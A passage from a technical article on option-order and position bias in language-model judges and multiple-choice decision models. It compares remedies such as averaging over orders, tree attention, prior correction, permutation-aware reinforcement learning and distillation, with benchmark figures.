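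There is good evidence that position bias is stronger when the two responses are closer in quality. In the MT-Bench study, when GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of questions. When it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which was closer in quality, that figure fell to 67.5%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between two responses but not on their difference in length.

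But disagreement also depends heavily on the judge. On SummEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than six times as many order-driven verdicts as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both judged the same summaries, so how close the summaries were in quality can't explain the difference. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a judge's uncertainty also didn't closely track human disagreement. When judges named a winner or a tie on MT-Bench, the correlation between the spread of the judge's probabilities and the spread of human verdicts was 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o and about zero for Llama.

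The tie rule also misses some close comparisons and treats others as close when they are not. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the probability that X is better when it is listed first and when it is listed second, in that order.

| Probabilities for X | Tie rule | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.51 | X wins | 0.515 | 0.01 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | tie | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | tie | 0.50 | 0.90 |
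| 0.95, 0.45 | tie | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The tie rule counts the first row, a close call, as a clear win and the last row, a fairly strong preference, as a tie. The mean handles both better. Neither the mean nor the tie rule can separate the second row, where the judge is unsure, from the third, where position decides almost everything. Recording the gap as well as the mean separates them.

Averaging hides how close two answers are only if the evaluator reduces the mean to a winner. Wang and colleagues measured the squared error of the final judgments, which penalizes confident mistakes. In all eight combinations of judge, dataset and reasoning setting, naming a winner from the averaged distribution gave a larger error than the tie rule, which supports the objection. But a graded score from the same distribution gave a smaller error than the tie rule in every combination. For GPT-4o without reasoning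 on MT-Bench, the errors were 0.154 for a named winner, 0.142 for the tie rule and 0.097 for the graded score.

For lists, disagreement between two orders is an even less reliable signal. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) had two models with 7 billion parameters rank 20 recommendations under eight orders. The difference between the rankings from two orders only weakly predicted how much the rankings would vary over four new orders, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.28. When the four orders included the original two, the correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72, largely because the same rankings were then part of both measurements. The difference between the original two rankings also didn't predict whether combining rankings would help. Combining them brought the balance between popular and less popular items closer to its target on one dataset and moved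 it further away on the other.

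## Remedies that need only one pass

Averaging makes a model process each question several times. This is a particular drawback for decision models, whose main attractions are speed and low cost. Liu and colleagues first measured how much existing models depend on option order, then used a single decision model to compare averaging with remedies that need less computation.

### Order sensitivity in ten decision models

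The audit covered eight open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and two commercial services, Jev from TypeSafe AI and OpenAI's Decisions API. Each question with K options was asked in K orders, with every option appearing once in every position. On MMLU-Pro, worst-order accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in every order, was below average accuracy for all ten systems, by 13.5% to 64.2% of the average. The most stable model, Mammoth 27B, had an average accuracy of 77.3% and a worst-order accuracy of 66.9%.

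The loss grew with the number of options. In CLINC150, the model has to pick the intent of a request to a voice assistant from a list. OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% of its average accuracy when the list had 4 intents and 55.8% when the same requests came with all 151. With the full list, its accuracy averaged 85.6%, but it answered only 37.8% of requests correctly under every order.

Part of this growth comes from the measure, because a question with 151 options appears in 151 orders and a single failure counts against the model. A model that got each request right 99.5% of the time, with random errors, would lose 1.5% of its accuracy over 4 orders and 53% over 151. However, two of its answers to the same request would differ only about 1% of the time, while the Decisions API had a flip rate of 13.5% per pair of orders with the full list, so randomness on that scale can't explain the API's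 result. Some of the flips could still be noise, since the account of the API tests doesn't mention repeated calls in the same order.

Errors also build up over several steps. In Mind2Web, a model navigates websites by choosing one page element after another. Under the worst option order, Mammoth 27B kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth, when eight of the ten models kept less than half.

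### Eight remedies on one model

For a controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a baseline decision model from Qwen3-1.7B on 891,107 examples, with the correct options spread evenly across positions. They then either applied each remedy to this model or retrained it with one change.

Two remedies adjust the model's output. Prior correction divides each option's probability by the model's estimated preference for that option's position. Per-position temperature scaling adjusts the model's confidence at each position, using temperatures fitted on labeled questions. A third remedy, shuffled training data, trains the model on repeated questions with the options in a new order each time.

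Three remedies, called ensembles, average over different orders of the options. The *random ensemble* uses a few random orders, and the *cyclic ensemble* uses the K rotations. The *filtered ensemble* follows a method from *Consider, Then Choose* (2026). The model first judges each option alone, as a yes-or-no question. The method then shortlists enough options to cover 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three, and averages over the rotations of this shortlist.

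The last two remedies change how the model processes the options. *Separate encoding* encodes the question and each option separately, then compares the results. *Tree attention* allows each option to attend to the question but not to the other options.

The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets, the drop in percentage points from average to worst-order accuracy, and the median time per question on one graphics card. The first time is for MMLU-Pro and the second is for CLINC150.

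| Remedy | Average accuracy | Drop | Time, up to 10 options | Time, 151 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 67.9% | 10.4 | 36 ms | 41 ms |
| Prior correction | 67.9% | 12.5 | – | – |
| Per-position temperatures | 68.0% | 10.4 | – | – |
| Shuffled training data, 2 epochs | 68.6% | 9.8 | – | – |
| Shuffled training data, 4 epochs | 67.7% | 9.5 | – | – |
| Random ensemble, 2 orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 47 ms | 81 ms |
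| Random ensemble, 4 orders | 68.5% | 5.0 | 49 ms | 135 ms |
| Random ensemble, 8 orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 81 ms | 268 ms |
| Cyclic ensemble | – | – | 90 ms | 4,785 ms |
| Filtered ensemble | 68.5% | 0.0 | 138 ms | 2,768 ms |
| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 0.0 | 39 ms | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0.0 | 39 ms | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, retrained | 67.9% | 0.0 | 39 ms | 44 ms |

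Each doubling of the number of random orders cut the drop by about 30%. At that rate, getting the drop below 1 point would take more than 64 orders. The cyclic ensemble took too much compute to evaluate on the two datasets with the longest lists. On the three datasets outside the model's training data, it reduced the drop from 12.4 to 5.0 points, a slightly smaller reduction than eight random orders gave.

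The filtered ensemble removed order sensitivity completely because its first stage scores each option alone, so the original order affects neither the shortlist nor its starting order. It was also among the most accurate methods, but on CLINC150 it averaged 98 passes per question, and its median time was nearly 70 times the baseline's.

Changing the order of the options during training reduced order sensitivity, but repeating the questions increased it and cancelled most of the benefit. In a control run, training for four epochs (passes through the data) with the options always in the same order raised the drop to 14.2 points, compared with 9.5 when the order changed each time. Average accuracy on the three unfamiliar datasets also fell, from 59.5% to 58.7% after two epochs and 57.1% after four, which suggests overfitting.

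Separate encoding removes order sensitivity but greatly reduces accuracy. Because the model processes each option without the question, it can match an option to the question's topic but not easily to its wording. When asked which item is not an electromagnetic wave, the model chose X-rays instead of sound. It scored 44.4% on negated questions like this one, compared with 68.0% for the baseline. However, the method beat the baseline on BANKING77, a set of banking requests, by 90.6% to 88.9%. Software can also store the processed options and reuse them for later requests, a saving that the timings don't include.

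### How tree attention works

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, a vector, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, *attention* adds a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. Each token also has a position number, which affects the weights. In an ordinary list, the vectors for the third option therefore depend on the two options before it and on its distance from the question. Tree attention removes both influences in five steps:

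1. The model processes the question as usual.
2. The tokens of each option draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option, but not on any other option.
3. The position numbers of every option start right after the question. With a question of 60 tokens and options of 5, 8 and 6 tokens, all three options start at 61. In an ordinary list they would start at 61, 66 and 74.
4. A final token, the read-out token, comes after the longest option, here at position 69. It draws on the question and all the options.
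5. The model compares the read-out token's vector with the vector at the end of each option, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

Reordering the options doesn't change the information available to an option's tokens or their position numbers, so every option keeps the same vectors. The read-out token also keeps its vector, because attention sums contributions and their order doesn't affect the total. The final probabilities are therefore identical, apart from rounding error. Rounding can change the answer when options are nearly tied, but it did so for the retrained model on at most 0.06% of pairs of orders, and on none at higher numerical precision.

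The retrained model matched the baseline's average accuracy, so its worst-order accuracy was 10.4 points higher. Applying tree attention to the baseline without retraining lowered its average accuracy by 1.1 points. Each training step took 20% longer, and on long documents the median time per question rose from 413 to 598 milliseconds. The method requires access to the model's internals, so someone who uses a hosted model can't add it.

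These results come from one family of models and one training recipe. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) tested the same design on Gemma 3 1B and two Qwen3 models and also found less sensitivity to option order, with competitive accuracy. Removing parts of the design showed that hiding the options from each other accounts for most of the reduction, and the shared position numbers remove the remaining sensitivity.

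### When options need to be compared

In an ordinary list, a later option's tokens can attend to earlier options. With tree attention, only the read-out token can compare options, and the comparison doesn't change the options' own vectors. If the last option is "both of the above", its vector can't reflect what the other options are, so the read-out token alone has to relate them.

Some options refer to positions, such as "the first two". Reordering the list changes what they mean, so no order-invariant method can handle them properly. Such options seem to be rare. In *AudioJev* (2026), Lv, Li and colleagues excluded questions with these options from their tests of order sensitivity, 32 of 10,000 in one audio benchmark and 9 of 1,000 in another.

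Hiding the options from one another lowered scores only slightly. The largest declines from the baseline were 0.8 points, on MMLU-Pro and on MASSIVE, another set of voice-assistant requests. But most options in these datasets make sense on their own, so the results are probably weak evidence about questions that require close comparison. Averaging over orders lets the model compare options, and averaging over eight random orders scored 0.8 points higher on average than tree attention. But its worst-order accuracy was lower, at 65.1% compared with 67.9%.

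Preventing options from influencing each other can also be an advantage. *Prism-1* (An, 2026) scores each option independently, so adding an option can't change the odds between two existing ones. An option whose text named another option as correct redirected none of Prism-1's decisions, compared with 3% to 55% for the other decision methods tested. Order-invariance alone doesn't give this protection. In the version of tree attention that Liu and colleagues tested, the read-out token still attends to every option, so a new one can shift the odds between the others.

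Choosing among released models can mean giving up some average accuracy for a guarantee that option order won't change the answer. The 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained with tree attention averaged 74.3% regardless of order. The slightly larger d3-mini averaged 78.9%, but its worst-order accuracy was 72.7%.

### Estimating the letter preference once

Prior correction is the cheapest remedy for a model that already exists. In the version that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, called PriDe, the model answers a small sample of questions, typically 5%, under all K rotations. For each sampled question, the estimated preference for letter j is

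$$\pi(j)\propto\exp\Big(\frac1K\sum_{\sigma}\ln P(j\mid x,\sigma)\Big)$$

where P(j | x, σ) is the probability of letter j under rotation σ. This is the geometric mean again, taken for each letter instead of each option, so the content cancels and the preference for each letter and its place remains. The method averages the estimates over the sample. The model then answers each remaining question once, and the method divides the probability of each letter by the average preference for it and rescales.

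The earlier two-option example gave position preferences of 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the model answers a new question with 0.70 for the first option and 0.30 for the second. Dividing each probability by the preference for its position gives 0.93 and 1.20, or 0.44 and 0.56 after rescaling, so the second option wins. This correction is right if the model has the same position preference on the new question, but if it has none there, the correction overturns a choice that was based on content.

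Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models from 2023 or earlier. The estimated preference barely changed whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. Correcting one subject with the preference estimated on another still reduced the lean, but accuracy fell slightly if the subjects were very different. The correction mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, whereas averaging also overturned confident ones. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias takes even less computation, but it made the lean worse, raising the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across letters on MMLU from 5.5 to 6.1.

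In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, prior correction, applied to positions instead of letters, lowered worst-order accuracy. The test was unfavorable to the method because the baseline's balanced training data probably left little overall position preference to correct, and because some datasets were small. CLINC150 had 200 test questions, and the method had to estimate 151 preferences from 10 of those questions. The drop in accuracy under the worst order rose from 10.7 to 16.9 points. On MMLU, which had 1,909 questions, the drop hardly changed, from 9.1 to 9.3 points.

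But Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the baseline's order sensitivity was specific to individual questions, so a shared correction couldn't remove it. This fits Ok and colleagues' finding that prior correction mainly reduces the positional skew, not the flip rate.

The average number of passes per question also depends on the number of options. If 5% of questions need all K rotations, the average is 1.15 with 4 options but 8.5 with 151. Reusing an estimate on many later questions brings the average down again.

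### Rewarding answers that agree across orders

Training can also reward consistency directly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Ordinary GRPO treats two option orders of the same question as unrelated prompts. If every answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, all answers to each prompt earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from either prompt.

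*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares each answer with the average over all the orders. In the example, answers in the first order count as better than average and those in the second as worse. The paper uses the four rotations and the reversed list for questions with four options, and both orders for pairwise judging.

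They also add a reward for consistency. On multiple-choice questions, an answer earns 1 point if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. It gains another point if it matches the most common answer across all the orders and loses one if it doesn't. Leaving out small terms for length and format, the totals are:

| | Matches the most common answer | Differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0 |
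| Wrong | 0 | −2 |

The reward is highest when the model is right under every order. But if the model's most common answer across orders is wrong, giving that answer earns 0, the same as giving the correct one, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the correct answer. Doubling the weight on consistency would favor the wrong answer, which would earn 1 while the correct answer earned −1. With the doubled weight, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

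The main results compare an untrained model that answers directly with a trained model that reasons first. A further test on Llama 3.1 8B separates the effect of training from the effect of reasoning first. On MT-Bench, consistency means the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. On GPQA, it means the share of the 24 option orders that produce the most common answer, averaged over questions.

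| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench consistency | GPQA accuracy | GPQA consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 59.6% | 25.2% | 27.3% | 40.0% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 68.7% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 53.9% |
| Trained, direct answer | 75.1% | 85.5% | 31.0% | 54.1% |
| Trained, with reasoning | 77.6% | 88.0% | 32.1% | 57.2% |

The training clearly improved judging, with or without reasoning. On GPQA's hard science questions, it made direct answers much more consistent but added only 3.3 points when the model reasoned.

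Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general. Ordinary GRPO alone raised Llama's consistency on MT-Bench to 80.6%. The stronger Qwen3-32B's consistency on the same benchmark was 83.4% without training, 90.6% with ordinary GRPO and 91.6% with the permutation-aware version. Unlike averaging, both forms of training need questions with known answers.

The trained models also remained sensitive to order. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between answers, the trained Llama gave the same verdict on 79.0% of pairs when only the labels were swapped, but on 45.5% when only the texts were. Most of its remaining bias on that benchmark was therefore towards a position in the list rather than a label.

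A related method from Lv and colleagues trains an audio model on each question with its options in two orders and penalizes differences between the two sets of probabilities. Compared with training on one order, this reduced the average divergence between orders by 60.5% on MMAR, a benchmark of questions about sound, speech and music, but the share of answers that changed with the order fell only from 18.2% to 15.4%.

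### Choosing the order that helps most

The remedies so far try to remove dependence on order. Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, argue that it is better to use this dependence, because some orders improve a model's performance. Their method, EMBER, trains an additional network to choose an order for the options before the language model answers. They report that EMBER outperforms a range of other methods.

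The theory allows this, since a favorable order can beat the average, as it did in the two-option example. EMBER also takes only one pass through the language model and aims to remove dependence on the original order. Its network is *permutation-equivariant*, meaning that reordering the input options reorders its output in the same way. The language model should then receive the same final list every time. In effect, EMBER learns a rule for sorting the options instead of using a fixed one such as alphabetical order.

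The most helpful order often depends on which option is correct. Phi-3-mini chose whatever was in position A on the radiator question, so the helpful order was the one with heat at A. A network can find that order reliably only if it can predict that heat is probably the answer, in which case the network is already answering the question. Other orders might help without revealing the answer, for example by placing two similar options side by side to help the model distinguish them. Comparing EMBER with a network of the same size, trained on the same questions to pick the answer directly, would show how much of the gain comes from the order.

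The gap between a model's accuracy with the best order for each question and its average accuracy across orders is also poor evidence of how much choosing an order could help. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right under at least one of the 24 orders on 99.9% of questions, but no network could learn to predict which order that would be.

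## Distilling a teacher averaged over orders

Distillation also needs only one pass per question, because it moves the averaging into the training of another model. Liusie and colleagues tested it in 2024 with teachers from two now-obsolete families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's FlanT5. They first measured whether averaging improved the teacher, since the method only makes sense if it does.

### What averaging did for the teachers

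The teacher's probabilities are averages over all 24 orders of four options, or over both orders of two texts. RACE++ consists of English reading exams for students in China, and CosmosQA tests everyday reasoning about short passages. On SummEval, the models chose the better of two summaries by coherence, consistency with the source, fluency or relevance. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with one order and then with the average.

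| Teacher | RACE++ | CosmosQA | ARC-Challenge | SummEval, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 86.7 → 87.3 | 85.7 → 86.1 | 73.6 → 74.1 | 69.2 → 71.7 |
| FlanT5-11B | 88.8 → 88.9 | 85.8 → 87.4 | 76.7 → 77.9 | 61.6 → 68.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.2 → 68.3 | 62.1 → 72.0 | 58.5 → 64.3 | 62.8 → 64.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.3 → 74.6 | 68.1 → 75.0 | 68.8 → 70.6 | 62.3 → 68.6 |

Averaging raised accuracy in all 28 combinations of model and task in the main results, including those for the other three SummEval criteria. The appendix has one exception, where FlanT5-3B's accuracy on a set of logic questions fell from 54.8% to 54.2%.

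The gains were largest where the model was most sensitive to order. FlanT5-11B had a permutation sensitivity of 0.10 on RACE++ and gained almost nothing, but when judging coherence its sensitivity was 0.42 and it gained 7.3 points. Liusie and colleagues suggest that FlanT5 had learned to ignore order on exam questions because its training included many of them, and that this didn't carry over to judging.

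These sensitivity figures seem to be on a scale twice as large as the one in the earlier invented example. The appendix lists a sensitivity of 0.99 for Llama 2 7B on the logic questions, but if the distance between two distributions ran from 0 to 1, even a model that always chose A would average at most 0.78 over the orders of four options. Llama 2 7B's 0.67 on RACE++ is therefore probably about 0.33 on the earlier scale.

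Prior correction with a single estimate of letter preference for the whole dataset hardly helped Llama 2 7B on RACE++. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 61.9%, and sensitivity fell only from 0.67 to 0.58. Estimating the preference separately for each question raised accuracy to 66.7% and lowered sensitivity to 0.35. Much of the bias was therefore a letter preference that varied by question. Estimating that preference requires all 24 orders, so this version saves no computation compared with averaging.

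### Two kinds of student

The students were small encoder models, which read a whole text at once and score each option without generating text. The largest, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, have about 330 million parameters each, a twentieth as many as Llama 2 7B.

The *plain student* simply learns to match the teacher's averaged distribution. Liusie and colleagues feared that such a small model might be unable to do a hard task on its own, so they also designed an *error-correction student*, which gets a hint from the teacher:

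1. The teacher reads the question once, in one order, and a program draws one answer from its probabilities.
2. The program adds this answer to the end of the student's prompt, for example as "Prediction: A".
3. The student reads the question, the options and the hint, and returns a probability for each option.
4. Training moves these probabilities towards the teacher's average over all orders.

The loss is

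$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim P(\cdot\mid x,\tau)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,S(\cdot\mid x,\tau,\tilde a)\big)\Big]$$

where x is a question, τ is the order the student sees, ã is the hint, P̄ is the teacher's average and S is the student's distribution. Leaving out ã gives the plain student's loss.

A biased hint can still be useful if the student has learned the bias. Take the teacher from the two-option example, which triples the weight of whichever option comes first. Suppose the content favors the first option by 0.6 to 0.4 on half the questions and the second option by the same margin on the other half. The teacher picks the first option 81.8% of the time when the content favors it and 66.7% of the time when it doesn't. The content therefore favors the hinted option with a probability of only 55% when the hint is "first", compared with 65% when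 the hint is "second". A student that has learned the teacher's bias can give more weight to hints that go against it, even before it uses the content.

If the teacher returns only text, the training targets are answers sampled under random option orders. The error-correction student then needs one more answer per question as its hint, both in training and at inference.

### What an ideal student would learn

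Drawing the teacher's order at random doesn't remove the bias by itself, because the result also depends on the order the student sees. Liusie and colleagues don't work through the alternatives, but they can be derived from the loss as follows.

Suppose the student sees the same prompt many times, with targets T that vary. Its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)\big]=\text{constant}-\sum_a \mathbb{E}[T(a)]\,\ln S(a)$$

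The constant doesn't depend on the student. By Gibbs' inequality, the sum is smallest in absolute value when S equals the mean of the targets. An ideal student, one that can represent any distribution and trains until the loss stops falling, therefore returns the average of all the targets paired with that exact prompt.

In the two-option example, the content justifies 0.6 for p, but the teacher gives p 0.818 when it comes first and 0.333 when it comes second. An ideal student would give p these probabilities:

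| Order the teacher sees | Student sees p first | Student sees q first |
|---|---|---|
| The same order as the student | 0.818 | 0.333 |
| A random order, drawn independently of the student's | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Always p first | 0.818 | 0.818 |

When the teacher and student see the options in the same order, each of the student's two prompts occurs with only one target, so the student copies the teacher's bias exactly. This happens even if a program shuffles the options for every question, as long as both models receive the same shuffle. It also happens when a developer trains a student on a model's saved prompts and answers.

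When the orders are independent, both prompts occur equally often with each target, so the mean target is 0.576, the average over orders. Asking the teacher once per example therefore leads to the same ideal student as asking it under every order, but the targets are noisier.

If the teacher always sees the options in one fixed order, the target never changes, so the student becomes order-invariant but keeps the error of that order. For example, if the teacher had always seen q first, the student would give p a probability of 0.333 under both orders and would always choose q. A test that measured only flips would not detect this error.

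The fixed-order result holds for training questions, whose targets an ideal student can memorize. On a new question, the student cannot infer which order the teacher would have been given. If the fixed orders are unrelated to the content, the favored option came first in about half of the similar training questions, so the best prediction is again near 0.576. The teacher's bias can carry over to new questions if the order follows a pattern. For example, if exam questions usually list numbers from smallest to largest, a teacher that prefers the first option would teach its student to prefer small numbers.

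### Results on reading comprehension

For RACE++, Llama 2 7B was the teacher. The figures for students are averages over four training runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Permutation sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 |
| Teacher, average over 24 orders | 68.3% | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa-large, plain | 26.9% | 0.09 |
| DeBERTa-large, plain | 47.9% | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa-large, error correction | 68.0% | 0.25 |
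| DeBERTa-large, error correction | 68.1% | 0.25 |

The plain students had the lowest sensitivity, but this was not a success, because RoBERTa-large scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A student that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have zero sensitivity but be useless for answering questions. Training can easily get stuck near this point, because equal probabilities are the best a student can do before it learns anything from the text.

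Liusie and colleagues conclude that the plain students weren't powerful enough for the task, but the results in the appendix suggest that training often failed instead. BERT-base, an older and generally weaker model, scored 45.6% as a plain student, far above RoBERTa-large, which is three times its size. DeBERTa-large averaged 47.9%, with a standard deviation of 21.0 points. Two runs at 26.9% and two at 68.9% would produce exactly these figures. The paper doesn't list the individual runs, so this is a reconstruction, but a spread that wide means the runs differed greatly. The researchers also reused a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, that they had chosen on SummEval rather than RACE++. If the reconstruction is right, the plain DeBERTa-large student matched its averaged teacher whenever training worked.

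The error-correction students trained reliably. The hints they received were right only 58.4% of the time, because a sampled answer is less accurate than the teacher's most probable one. DeBERTa-large scored 9.7 points higher than the hints and almost matched the averaged teacher. BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, scored 57.7% and probably did little more than copy the hint.

The error-correction student is still sensitive to option order, partly because it uses the teacher's answer as a hint. If reordering the options changes that answer, the student's probabilities also change. The student still needs one call to the large teacher for every question, so it eliminates only the extra passes that averaging requires.

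The researchers didn't train a student on answers from a teacher asked in a single order, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from averaging the targets and how much from training on many examples. They also didn't train one on the correct answers, which RACE++ supplies. The training loss doesn't use correct answers, but the researchers used accuracy on a separate set of questions to choose which version of each student to keep.

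### Results on judging summaries

The teacher for SummEval was FlanT5-11B. The students trained on summaries of 70 news articles, and the test used 20 other articles from the same collection. The figures for students are averages over six runs.

| Model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.6% | 70.5% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| Teacher, both orders averaged | 68.9% | 79.7% | 61.4% | 67.0% |
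| DeBERTa-large, plain | 65.1% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| DeBERTa-large, error correction | 66.1% | 70.9% | 64.8% | 63.3% |

Here the plain student worked without a hint. Its sensitivity was 0.03 or 0.04 on every criterion, compared with 0.38 to 0.44 for the teacher in a single order. It was also more accurate than the single-order teacher on all four criteria, but its lead was only 1.0 point on consistency and 0.4 on relevance, about the size of the variation between runs.

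The student scored 8.2 points lower than the averaged teacher on consistency but 3.5 points higher on fluency. A plausible reason is that fluency can be judged from the summary alone, whereas judging consistency requires checking each claim against the article, which is harder for a small model. The student could surpass its teacher on fluency because it fits one rule to many comparisons, which can cancel the teacher's errors on individual pairs.

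Some smaller students varied a lot between runs. The plain DeBERTa-base student averaged 67.1% on consistency with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so a developer would need to train and test several before using one.

### How much data the students needed

DeBERTa-large stopped improving on coherence after about 2,000 training examples. The error-correction student needed about 30,000 examples on RACE++ to match the averaged teacher's accuracy.

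When sampled answers replaced the teacher's probabilities, accuracy on RACE++ levelled off at 32 answers per question. With only a few answers per question, the DeBERTa-large student was more accurate than a majority vote of the teacher's answers. The student can learn the teacher's tendencies from thousands of questions, whereas a vote uses only the answers to one. Comparisons between two texts would probably need fewer samples because there are only two probabilities to estimate.

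All of these students were tested on the same kind of question they were trained on. Liusie and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the students remain accurate and stable on other tasks, even slightly different ones. A developer with several kinds of questions may therefore need a separate training set for each.

### When training pays for itself

Distillation requires extra compute once, for training, while averaging requires it at every query. The break-even point, in queries, is the number of teacher passes used to produce the training targets divided by the number of passes the student saves per query. The table uses the amounts of data that Liusie and colleagues found sufficient, but the calculation is not theirs.

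| Student | Teacher passes for the targets | Method it replaces | Passes saved per query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, coherence | 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 | Averaging both orders | 2 | 2,000 queries |
| Plain, coherence | 4,000 | One biased pass | 1 | 4,000 queries |
| Error correction, RACE++ | 30,000 × 24 = 720,000 | Averaging 24 orders | 23 | 31,000 queries |
| Error correction, RACE++ | 720,000 | Averaging four rotations | 3 | 240,000 queries |
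| Error correction, RACE++, targets from four rotations | 30,000 × 4 = 120,000 | Averaging four rotations | 3 | 40,000 queries |

The student's computation hardly changes these numbers. Training DeBERTa-large for two rounds on 30,000 examples takes about as much computation as 8,500 forward passes through Llama 2 7B, assuming a training step takes three times the computation of a forward pass. Liusie and colleagues report about two hours on a graphics card for each RACE++ run.

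If each training target takes as many passes as averaging takes per query, a plain student breaks even on compute after answering as many queries as it had training examples. The error-correction student needs slightly more queries to break even with averaging over 24 orders, and a third more with four, because it still requires one teacher pass per query. It never saves compute over a single biased pass, so its advantage there is accuracy.

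The last row of the table is probably the most realistic comparison for exam questions, since few developers would run 24 orders for every query. But Liusie and colleagues trained only on targets from all 24 orders, so the comparison assumes that targets from the rotations work equally well.

Reusing the processed question reduces the computation needed for averaging, so distillation takes longer to break even. Suppose the passage and question have 400 tokens and the options have 40. Four rotations then require processing 560 tokens instead of 1,760, which is 120 more than a single order. With targets from four rotations, the error-correction student would break even after 140,000 queries instead of 40,000. Distillation therefore saves the most computation when a plain student can replace the teacher entirely.

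Distillation takes more calls when the service returns only text. With 32 answers for each target and one for the hint, 30,000 examples take 990,000 calls, and the student needs 330,000 queries to break even with averaging over four rotations. Both counts start again from zero whenever the type of question changes enough to require new training.

### Generative models as students

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with generative language models that learn to choose option letters from an averaged teacher. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) reports an earlier test in which Llama 2 7B was trained on correct answers instead of a teacher's averaged answers, using science and medical questions with the options in every order. This made the model much harder to mislead by reordering the options than ordinary training did, but some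 orders still led it to wrong answers.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication. Its models grade 20 documents in one prompt by how well each answers a search query. Each document's score is the average of the grades 0 to 3, weighted by the model's probability for each grade, so the models don't generate any text. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as both teacher and student, with training data from about 30,000 web searches.

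The experiments compared several ways of training the student. Some students learned from scores that the teacher gave with the documents in one order, and others from scores averaged over ten random orders. With *shuffled views*, the student learned from one-order scores but saw the documents in several orders. With a *consistency penalty*, the student also learned from one-order scores, but it graded the same documents in two orders and was penalized for differences between the two sets of grades.

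The table gives averages over 18 test collections. Ranking quality is nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instability is roughly the share of document pairs whose relative order changes when the input order does. Overlap is the similarity between the sets of documents that score above a fixed threshold under two input orders, with 1 meaning the sets are identical.

| Model | Ranking quality | Instability | Overlap |
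|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one order | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.439 |
| Untrained, average of ten orders | 0.465 | 0.180 | 0.707 |
| Trained on one-order scores | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.656 |
| Trained on ten-order averages | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.743 |
| One-order scores, shuffled views | 0.455 | 0.129 | 0.760 |
| One-order scores, consistency penalty | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.835 |

This experiment includes the comparison that the 2024 study lacked. Averaging the targets reduced instability from 0.209 to 0.130, with almost no change in ranking quality. The student's single pass was also more stable than its teacher's average over ten orders, though its ranking quality was slightly lower. Using fewer orders per target reduced instability less, to 0.176 with two orders, 0.153 with three and 0.161 with five.

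But shuffled views were just as effective and needed only one teacher pass per example instead of ten. This fits the argument about fixed orders. If the student can't predict which order the teacher saw for each target, the errors that order causes tend to cancel across thousands of examples.

Across 12 base models, students trained with the consistency penalty were always more stable than students trained on averaged scores. Training with the penalty on only 1,000 labeled searches gave more stable rankings than training on averaged scores from 30,000 searches on all but one of the public collections. None of the students became fully order-invariant. The penalty's main drawback is that each training step takes about twice as long.

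Frohmann and colleagues also provide some evidence that the benefit of averaging carries over to new subjects, although the task stayed the same. Training on averaged scores made the top ten results more stable than training on one-order scores did on all 18 collections. Thirteen of these came from outside the web-search data used for training, including scientific, financial and legal texts.

A separate experiment, in which models ranked four to eight candidate responses to each prompt, is closer to multiple choice. The models supplied pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, which developers use to train other models. Reordering the candidates changed the pair in 86.9% of comparisons after training on one-order scores, 72.4% after training on averages and 66.1% with the consistency penalty. The untrained model's average over ten orders did slightly better, at 63.6%. Training on averaged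 targets can therefore leave a model very sensitive to order when the candidates are hard to tell apart.

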